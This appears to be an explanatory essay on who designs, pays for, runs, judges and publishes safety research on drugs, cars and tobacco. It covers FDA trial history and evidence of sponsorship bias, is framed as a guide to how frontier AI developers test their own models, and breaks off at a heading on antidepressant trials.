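# Industry-funded and independent safety research in pharmaceuticals, automobiles and tobacco, and what it suggests for AI

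## The six jobs within a safety study

Industry-funded safety research is the study of a product's dangers, paid for by the company that makes it. Drug companies run most of the trials that regulators rely on when they approve a medicine, carmakers crash their own prototypes, and tobacco companies studied for decades what cigarette smoke does to the body. Governments, universities, insurers and charitable foundations study the same products, and people usually call their work independent. The balance between the two differs by industry. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove through trials that their medicines work. Governments, consumer groups and insurers publish crash ratings alongside the carmakers' own tests. The American cigarette companies set up a committee in the 1950s to pay outside scientists. Artificial intelligence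 now raises the question of who should study a product's dangers, because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (the frontier developers) do much of the safety testing themselves.

A sponsor is a company that pays for a study of its own product and usually designs and controls the study. Clinical researchers also use the word for the institution that takes legal responsibility for a trial, which may be a university. Research counts as independent when the company whose product is under study does not control the question, data or publication, no matter who pays.

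Who funded a study therefore does not determine who controlled the rest of it. AYUMI, a Japanese drug company, funded *Comparison of the efficacy and safety of acetaminophen versus NSAIDs*, a trial in older people with arthritic hips and knees, with some help from a university. The investigators report that the company had no control over the data, the analysis or the paper, and that an academic statistician independent of the company did the calculations. A British public program funded *CODIFI2*, a trial of two ways of sampling infected foot ulcers, and had fixed the type of patient, the intervention and the main outcomes in advance. The investigators nevertheless describe the funder as uninvolved in the design, which makes sense only if choosing a question and designing a study are separate jobs. *Baseline and placebo-related imaging, cerebrospinal fluid, plasma biomarker, and cognitive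 findings* describes an Alzheimer's prevention trial in Colombia that had both public and company money. The drug company Genentech and its parent Roche shared the decisions on design, data, analysis and publication with a research institute, while the US National Institute on Aging advised and approved appointments to the committee that monitored the data.

Arrangements like AYUMI's are rare. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, examined 200 recent trials from leading medical journals, all funded only by companies and with at least one academic author. Academics carried out every part without the company or a contractor in just 8 of them.

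A safety study consists of six jobs: choosing the question, paying, running the study, holding the data, judging the result and publishing it. Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, uses a similar scheme of four points where a funder's interest can enter: the question, the method, the conduct of the study and publication. She presented this "cycle of bias" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). The list of six adds paying, holding the data and judging the result because a different party can do each.

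### One invented study, job by job

Suppose a company sells a sleeping pill and hears that some elderly customers have fallen at night after taking it.

*Choosing the question.* The company could ask whether the pill makes people over 75 fall during a year of use, or whether healthy adults under 60 sleep longer during four weeks on it. Both are proper scientific questions, but only a study of the first could detect the falls. The company can also choose the comparator, the treatment or placebo against which researchers test a drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial cannot show that a rival's pill causes fewer falls.

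*Paying.* The main practical reason companies pay for so many large trials is that they are expensive. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report randomized trials, puts the median cost of a drug company's phase 3 trial (the large, late kind that usually precedes approval) at $21.4 million between 2010 and 2015. Trials funded by Britain's public health research institute cost about £1.3 million on average, partly because the state already pays for the hospitals and research staff. Companies may also pay in kind, with free drugs, statisticians or medical writers. If a company lends its statistician to the sleeping-pill trial, it is helping to judge the study as well as pay for it.

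*Running the study.* In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. For example, a computer might assign 1,000 elderly volunteers to a pill and another 1,000 to a placebo. Someone must recruit the patients, hand out the tablets and decide whether a woman who slid off her bed had a "fall" or "dizziness". *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared the protocols (the written plans) of 69 company-run trials in *The Lancet* with the published papers. In 52 of them, the sponsor or a contract research organization, which runs trials for a fee, entered the data without any academic author taking part. Academics entered the data alone in one trial. In 40 trials the sponsor could see results as they came in, and in 24 of those it could stop the trial early for a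 broad range of reasons or without any constraint.

*Holding the data.* Whoever keeps the database controls who may recount the falls. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsors or their contractors stored the data in 44 of the 69 trials and academics in one; for most of the others they could not tell. Data from later trials are hardly more open. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials. Outsiders could already get the data from 1 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and from 15 of the other 297. But the full protocol was available for 92% of the industry-only trials, against 72% of the rest.

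*Judging the result.* Suppose 30 of the 1,000 people on the pill fall, and 20 of the 1,000 on placebo. The relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, here 3% over 2%, or 1.5. Because chance affects these counts, statisticians calculate a 95% interval around the relative risk. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.6, which includes 1, the value that means no difference. The company's statistician can therefore correctly write that the trial found no statistically significant rise in falls, while a doctor who treats elderly patients can correctly write that falls rose by half and that the pill might more than double them. If the company had enrolled ten times as many people and seen the same rates, the interval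 would have been about 1.3 to 1.8 and the rise would have been statistically significant, so the choice of trial size affected what the company could report.

*CONSORT 2025* reports a review in which company-funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average compared with other trials. The interval, from −6% to 15%, includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. In trials where the company strongly influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, the exaggeration was 12%, with an interval from 3% to 19%, which excludes zero. The comparison suggests that control matters more than money, but doesn't prove it because the two intervals overlap.

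Companies often do the first round of judging themselves. Sponsors or their contractors analyzed the data without academics in 40 of the 69 *Lancet* trials, and academics analyzed the data independently in 2. Regulators and journal reviewers judge later, and the reviewers often see little beyond the manuscript.

*Publishing.* The company may have a right to see the paper first, or to stop it. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. A right to disapprove is much more serious, but the researchers counted the two together because the wording was often too vague to separate them.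 How often companies use these rights is harder to measure. Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed the lead academics of their 200 trials, and of the 80 who answered, 3 reported that the company had delayed publication and 9 reported disagreements with it. Only 29 said that academics had the final say on the design. Most called the collaboration beneficial, and *Shining a light on industry collaboration* (Rasmussen and Lundh, 2018) includes large grants and papers in prominent journals among the benefits they named. Academics who want to keep those benefits may never do anything that would lead a company to use its veto.

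### Why a company looks for faults and keeps them quiet

A company usually wants to learn about a fault early, when it is cheap to fix. What it wants later depends on who bears the cost. Suppose a carmaker has sold 100,000 cars with a door latch that can fail. If nobody acts, the latch will injure 40 people, causing $500,000 of harm each, or $20 million in all. A recall would cost $100 a car, or $10 million. Most of the injured will never trace their injury to the latch, and the company expects only 8 of them to win compensation, so its expected liability is $4 million. The recall would therefore prevent harm worth twice its cost but leave the company $6 million worse off.

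If the engineers had found the weak latch in a prototype, a stronger one might have added $5 a car, and the company would have spent that $500,000 to avoid $4 million in claims. If the company publishes what it knows after the cars are sold, more victims will sue, and once more than 20 of them win, a recall costs less than paying the claims. Concealment therefore preserves the gap between harm and liability that makes the repair unprofitable. This calculation leaves out fines, punitive damages and lost trust, which would add to the company's losses if the secret came out. It also leaves out the consciences of the people involved.

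Lost sales give a company another reason for silence, and economists have worked out the consequences. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that do not at first know the harm *h* their product will do. Each can pay a cost *k* to find out. Customers buy less when they expect more harm, so profit π(*h*) falls as *h* rises. If the law forces firms to reveal what they learn, testing is worth

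E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to a firm: its average profit when customers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume the average harm. The firm tests if *k* is no larger than that.

If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and withhold bad ones. Customers cannot tell a firm that hid a bad result from one that never tested, so silence lowers their opinion of a product only partly. (If they knew that every firm had tested, they would take silence as a sign of a bad result, and firms would have to disclose.) Being able to hide bad results makes testing more worthwhile for firms, so more of them test. A duty to disclose therefore makes the public record more complete but reduces the amount of research.

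Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can leave society better off, depending on whether the extra good news outweighs the hidden bad news and the cost of the tests. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had argued more firmly for making sellers disclose, on the grounds that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information. The choice depends largely on whether a government can order testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if it could do so perfectly, a duty to disclose would not discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

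Liability also changes the result. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. If every victim collects in full, customers don't need to know the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect in the model. The carmaker with the bad latch would then face the whole $20 million, so it would pay for the recall. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and the trade-off between testing and disclosure returns.

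The model also assumes that a firm can prove a good result to its customers, for instance by having a reputable independent body confirm it. A company that believes its product is safe therefore has a commercial reason to let someone else judge its safety.

### Who does each job in the three industries

The table shows how safety research is usually arranged in each industry. The tobacco column describes the decades before cigarette companies were subject to a product regulator.

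| Job | Drugs | Cars | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Company, within the regulator's demands for approval | Carmaker, within government safety standards; rating bodies for their own tests | Company |
| Paying | Company for most trials before approval; public agencies and charities for some others | Carmaker for development tests; governments, insurers and consumer groups for ratings | Company for its own laboratories and for grants; public bodies for independent studies |
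| Running the study | Company or contractor, with doctors who treat the patients | Carmaker's engineers; outside laboratories for ratings | Company scientists, contractors or grant holders |
| Holding the data | Company, with submissions to the regulator | Carmaker, with some reports to the regulator | Company for internal work; grant holders for some outside work |
| Judging the result | Company analysts, then regulator and journal reviewers | Carmaker, then regulator; rating bodies for their own tests | Company scientists and lawyers; public health bodies for independent studies |
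| Publishing | Company staff and academic co-authors | Rarely anyone for internal tests; rating bodies for ratings | Company, selectively; outside scientists for their own work |

The drug column has the firmest support, because Lundh, Rasmussen, Kasenda and their colleagues counted who did what in hundreds of trials. Carmakers keep most of their development tests private, so outsiders cannot make a similar count. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is an exception to carmakers' control over the research they pay for. The epidemiologist David Michaels praised it in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) because its funders, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, balance each other.

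The evidence on tobacco comes largely from company files made public through lawsuits. They show that the industry controlled some work that carried an outside scientist's name. An article on academic freedom in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, describes a study of secondhand smoke for which tobacco companies framed the question, designed the research, supplied the data and wrote the paper.

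Published papers are a poor guide to the division of labor, even in medicine. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors implied that they had been free to publish as they liked, but in 18 cases the protocol had restricted them. Lundh and colleagues examined 12 company-funded trials that looked independent and found signs in 8 that the sponsor had written the protocol, could stop the trial, had imposed confidentiality or had influenced the manuscript. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers protocols, now calls for a statement of the funder's role and authority in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. *CONSORT 2025* asks the same of the finished paper, including whether the funder had the final decision. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which drew on the industry's papers about another secondhand-smoke study, likewise urged journals to require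 disclosure of the sponsor's involvement as well as its funding. Its researchers could reconstruct that involvement only because millions of pages of internal tobacco documents had become public.

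## Company-run drug trials under the 1962 US drug law

In the United States, a drug company runs and pays for the trials of its own medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results before the company may sell it. This arrangement took shape after two disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 105 people died. Thind and Kowey (2020), in *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, trace the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to the public outcry over these deaths. The act required a company to file evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

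Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in 1960. One of her first assignments was the Merrell company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She told Merrell that its safety data were inadequate, which restarted the 60-day review period, and did the same each time the company resubmitted. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users. She asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company had none. Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

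Kelsey had judged the company's evidence and refused to accept it, without running any experiments herself. But the FDA had little control over drugs still under test. Companies could send them freely to qualified investigators as long as the label marked them as investigational (Mikami, 2017, *Orphans in the Market*). Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, many of whom kept poor records of who took it.

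Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to control the drug industry and lower its prices had too little support to pass the Senate. After the thalidomide news, Congress passed a heavily revised version in October 1962, without most of the price provisions. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments require companies to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Trial patients must give informed consent, and companies must report side effects that appear after the drug goes on sale. The FDA then required sponsors to notify it before starting human trials. Mikami reports that when the agency asked for a list of the drugs already in trials, companies withdrew a quarter of them.

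### From the animal laboratory to the label

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests, which show roughly how poisonous a compound is and what first dose might be safe for people. At this stage the company usually does all six jobs itself or hires a contractor for some of them.

The FDA becomes involved when the sponsor asks permission to test the drug in people. The sponsor submits the animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, the plans for the first trials, the investigators' qualifications and the consent forms. The trials may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days and an ethics board, called an institutional review board, approves them. The board may belong to the hospital where the trial takes place or be a commercial board that charges the sponsor a fee. It judges whether the risks to patients are acceptable and whether the consent form explains them,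 but it does not judge the trial's results.

Human trials usually come in three phases. Thind and Kowey describe phase 1 as a test of safe dosage in some 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, phase 2 as a first test of effectiveness in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 as a test in thousands. In all three phases, the company pays, the company or its contractor organizes the work and keeps the database, and doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the patients and record what happens. Actual trials are often smaller than this. Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, examined the pivotal trials (the ones on which the FDA mainly relies) for 49 drugs approved in 2020. The trials had between 19 and 2,230 participants, and almost a quarter had no second group for comparison.

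After phase 2, the company and the agency meet to agree on the design of phase 3. This is the FDA's main chance to influence what the trials test, including the choice of comparator. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, written while they were senior FDA officials, acknowledge criticism that the agency let companies test new drugs against treatments that Americans no longer receive. Companies, meanwhile, complain that the agency changes its mind. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine because the comparator was not the best available. Moderna's chief executive replied that the agency had agreed to the study before it began (European Pharmaceutical Review, *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*). A week later the FDA agreed to review the vaccine, on condition that Moderna run another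 study in older adults.

During a large trial, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians may review the accumulating results while the investigators remain blind to them. If patients in one group are dying faster, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor usually makes the final decision. The sponsor also appoints and pays the committee's members.

The company then submits all its animal and human data, with its own analysis. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to reach a decision within 10 months after that. Sponsors send individual patient records as well as averages, so the agency can recalculate the results. In The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, said that reviewers typically analyze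 the material from scratch so that the company's presentation does not sway them. For instance, an FDA statistician can put patients who dropped out back into the calculation and check whether the drug still shows a benefit.

Recalculating the results cannot detect invented patients, so inspectors visit some clinics and compare the submitted data with the medical records. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. One inspection exposed a doctor in Alabama who had enrolled about 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and fabricated much of her data. She went to prison. The FDA nevertheless presented that trial to an advisory committee in January 2003 without telling the members about the suspected fraud. It approved Ketek the following year based on other evidence.

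Advisory committees are panels of outside specialists whom the FDA consults on difficult applications. They judge trial results in public, but the agency does not have to follow their advice. In 2020 a committee reviewed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Ten of its eleven voting members declined to accept the company's one favorable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021.

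The last step is the label, the official description of what the drug treats, at what dose and with what risks. The company drafts it and the FDA can insist on changes. Thind and Kowey note that the agency must also inspect the factory. Once it approves a drug, the FDA publishes much of its review. The company still largely decides what to send to medical journals.

### The drugs already on sale

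The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency lacked the staff to review thousands of them, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to do it. The academy set up 30 panels of six specialists each for the Drug Efficacy Study. The panels weighed evidence submitted by manufacturers together with published research, FDA files and their own clinical experience, but ran no new trials. They rated each of some 16,000 claims on the labels of about 4,000 products, from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

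The FDA then gave manufacturers time to find better evidence for the doubtful claims, and acted on those that remained unsupported. By 1984 it had considered 3,443 products and found 1,051, about 31%, not effective. It also removed individual claims from the labels of other drugs that stayed on sale. "Not effective" meant that the company had not proved its claim, so some of the 1,051 may have worked.

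The study also forced the FDA to define an adequate trial. When the agency tried to remove Panalba, a profitable combination of two antibiotics, its maker Upjohn pointed to years of sales and satisfied doctors. A federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success was not substantial evidence. That year the FDA issued detailed rules for well-controlled trials, including requirements for a proper comparison group and steps to reduce bias.

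### Why the trials stayed with the companies

The 1962 definition of evidence calls for investigations by "experts qualified by scientific training and experience", according to the wording reproduced in Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). It doesn't specify who must employ or pay those experts, so it doesn't require the company to run the trials.

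Companies kept the job of testing drugs mainly because Congress built on the 1938 system, in which they already assembled the evidence. Requiring better evidence from them cost the government little, while a public testing body would have needed money, laboratories and doctors. The thalidomide case also seemed to show the need for a stronger regulator, since a single reviewer with limited powers had kept the drug off the market. And it is reasonable to make the company that will profit from a drug pay to show that it works.

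Others have proposed a public alternative. Senator Gaylord Nelson called in the early 1970s for a national drug-testing center. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a National Center for Clinical Pharmacology in 1978, whose duties would have included developing drugs with little commercial value, but his bill failed that year and again in 1979. An FDA task force preferred to lend companies money for trials of such drugs. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggested in 2004 that drug companies pay a share of their revenue to a public institute, which would commission the trials.

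Britain had meanwhile shown on a small scale that a government could take a company's place as a drug's sponsor. A Cambridge doctor, J. M. Walshe, had found a treatment for Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder, but no company would make it. According to Mikami, the health department obtained the trial certificate itself in 1978 and worked with a chemical firm to produce the drug.

Publicly funding trials for every drug would be expensive. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, so the 75 pivotal trials that Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues counted for 2020 would have cost between $2.3 billion and $11.3 billion, excluding trials of drugs that failed. A tax on companies could cover the cost, but a public body would still have to choose which drugs deserved a trial. Companies that no longer paid for failure would also have less reason to drop weak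 candidates.

### Whether the law cost patients new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments in a 1973 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Each year from 1951 to 1962, companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before). From 1963 to 1970, they introduced only about 16 a year. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. His model predicted no fall, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

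He then looked for a benefit from the law. He reasoned that if companies had often sold useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so sales of drugs introduced before the law would have fallen faster than sales of those introduced after it. He found little difference. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

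Critics replied that introductions of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, regulation accounts for a large part of the American decline but not all of it. The comparison may understate the effect of regulation, because Britain introduced voluntary safety checks in 1963.

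FDA officials argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor ones and that important advances had not become rarer. A count like Peltzman's cannot test this claim, because it gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as another antihistamine. Other economists objected to his measure of benefit, which assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. But many patients recover without treatment, and doctors can easily credit the drug for the recovery. The Drug Efficacy Study supports this objection, since doctors had been prescribing many of the products the FDA later found not effective.

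Peltzman's argument is stronger on delay. In the 1970s the pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna complained of a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached Americans later than patients elsewhere. Companies also withdrew a quarter of their trial drugs after 1962, which suggests a further loss. Grant Liddle, who represented a society of clinical researchers, suspected that most of these drugs were a low commercial priority. A company that must pay for its own trials has little reason to show that an unprofitable drug works.

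### Industry fees and missing staff

To speed up drug reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median review took 26.6 months before the fee law and 9.9 months after 2012, when Congress widened the fast-track programs.

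The FDA now depends on company fees to review drugs. Its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion cost of reviewing drugs, or 77%, a higher share than for the agency as a whole. A full application cost a company about $4.3 million, and each product on sale cost about $404,000 a year. A company does not buy a particular decision, because the FDA pools the fees and charges the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. Congress made the fees conditional on a minimum level of tax funding, to keep them from replacing public money altogether.

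The greater danger lies in the program's terms. Congress has to renew it every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its goals with the industry, and current funding runs to September 2027. Because the FDA could lose most of its review budget, it has a strong reason to meet the deadlines that matter to the companies paying the fees. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed their data.

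Staff losses in 2025 added to the strain. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reports that between June and September the agency's drug center shrank by 13% and its center for vaccines and other biological products by 14%. A shortage of fees did not cause the losses, since unspent fee money grew from $297 million to $414 million over the fiscal year. PharmaVoice attributes part of the loss to an early-retirement program that removed managers with decades of experience, and it counts about 2,200 open positions. In November 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 jobs were still open.

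The effect on reviews is disputed. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions, most of them anonymous, said that meetings had slowed and scientific advice had got worse. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), by the consultancy The FDA Group, cites an Endpoints News analysis in which reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new drugs approved that year. That analysis covers only approved drugs, and meeting a deadline does not show that a review was thorough. The FDA has also promised to review selected "national priority" drugs in one to two months, but Kesselheim doubts that it has the resources to do so without cutting corners.

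### One trial or two

For decades the FDA read the plural "investigations" in the 1962 law to require at least two trials. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works. Approvals based on a single trial became common, especially for cancer and rare diseases. Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of new drugs with two or more pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17. In 2020, 28 of 49 new drugs had only one pivotal trial.

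In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine and biologics center, and Marty Makary, the commissioner, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They conceded that there was a statistical case for requiring two trials. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. The chance of this happening in two trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

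The difference matters more when fewer of the drugs that reach a final trial work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so one approved drug in five is useless. With two trials, 81 working drugs pass and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 work, a single trial passes 450 of them and about 12 useless drugs, so under 3% of approved drugs are useless. A second trial would reject almost all of those 12, but also 45 drugs that work.

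Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology has made companies much better at picking drugs that work. They cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and whose effect later showed up in national death rates. They add that two trials with the same bad comparator share the same flaw. The 2020 approvals give this some support, since most of the drugs with more than one pivotal trial had the same comparator in all of them. A single trial also saves money and leaves reviewers more time to examine it. The FDA could still demand two trials where a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is a laboratory measure.

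Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, said in The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) that the change made sense and would mainly affect common diseases, because the agency already accepted one trial for cancers and rare diseases. But companies can find enough patients with common diseases for a second trial, so the usual excuse for skipping it is weaker. A second trial also helps reveal rare harms. If none of 1,500 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 1 in 500; if none of 3,000 does, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000.

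Other critics fear that companies will market drugs whose trials succeeded by luck. Deva Puranam, a former safety executive at the drugmaker Viatris, proposed that a lone trial be larger and more diverse, or that the FDA strictly enforce requirements for studies after approval. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had made the change. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts asked whom the two men had consulted, and Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found their other criteria reasonable but wanted more detail than a short article could hold. Richard Pazdur, the agency's longtime cancer chief, cited the policy as one reason he left.

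Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of studies per drug fell over time. The share with industry sponsors rose, while the number supported by the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, fell.

The new default may not last. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) records that Prasad left in April and Makary in May. In June the FDA issued revised draft guidance that explains when a single trial can be enough but, according to Mondaq, does not explicitly endorse a single trial as the default. The acting commissioner has since written that the agency lists its policies in its guidance database, so the status of the February article is in doubt.

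## How company sponsorship shifts trial results

FDA reviewers see all the trials in a company's application, while doctors mostly rely on the ones that reach medical journals. Researchers have therefore spent decades checking whether published trials turn out better for a drug when its manufacturer sponsors them. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

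Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues found 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company studies were 1.27 times as likely to report a favorable result (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37, pooled from 25 papers). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favorable results, about 64 of every 100 company studies would. Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show whether sponsorship affects those findings.

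Careless research does not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups of trials assigned patients at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling patients, or kept track of patients afterward. Company trials did better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. Lundh and his colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks cannot detect.

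Companies may also sponsor better drugs, since they drop weak candidates before paying for a large trial. Comparing only trials that asked the same question is a fairer test. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. The 12% exaggeration reported in *CONSORT 2025* comes from the studies that checked whether the funder had influence over the trial. The studies that sorted trials by funding alone found no clear difference, with a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), where a ratio below 1 means that company trials showed larger benefits. A gap this large between the two kinds of study would arise by chance alone about once in 50 times.

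More recent evidence is mixed. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger database of 4,936 trials. The preliminary ratio for company funding, based on about a fifth of the data, was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so funding alone may matter after all. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 trials, all with industry funding. The results favored the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and publication rights, and in 63% of the rest. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials in Hand Surgery* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 trials. About 47% of industry-funded trials had positive results, against 37% of those without funding. The ratio of these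 two rates is almost the same as Cochrane's, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

### Doses, rivals and wording

A company can favor its drug without inventing or altering data. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that directly compared newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favored. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of them. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore favor different ones, depending on which manufacturer had paid.

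Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor, and dose was the most common. Studies in the mid-1990s had shown that risperidone works best at about 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without working better. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in its own trials, while several competitors allowed up to 12. In some trials, competitors gave too little olanzapine, capping it at 15 milligrams when 20 was the most effective dose.

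A trial that lasts only a few weeks can have a similar effect. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength, so olanzapine gets more time to work. The choice of patients can also favor one drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its rivals entered trials, so some patients had already taken it without benefit. Risperidone was likely to fail again in these patients if a trial didn't exclude them.

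Sponsors also choose what counts as success. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In two of the trials, the margin would have let the company declare its drug equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the existing drug's improvement. If the existing drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug that lowered it by 13 could qualify. Another trial kept only the patients who had improved in the first weeks and then measured their further improvement, so its results are a poor guide to how well the drug worked for everyone who started the trial.

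Conclusions can also go further than the results. Some abstracts described in detail the side effects that favored the sponsor's drug, but mentioned the others without saying whether the differences were statistically significant. Cochrane's reviewers found this pattern more widely in six papers that compared conclusions with results, where the two agreed about 17% less often in company-sponsored studies than in others.

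A trial with any of these features can have perfect randomization and blinding, which helps explain why the standard checks miss them. But Heres and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the features changed the results, and the two of them who looked for the features knew each trial's sponsor. A comparison without a company sponsor at least avoids the circular pattern in which each sponsor's drug wins. Freudenreich (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, summarizes a large trial independent of industry in which olanzapine and risperidone both beat quetiapine, but neither clearly beat two much older drugs.

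### The antidepressant trials that the FDA saw

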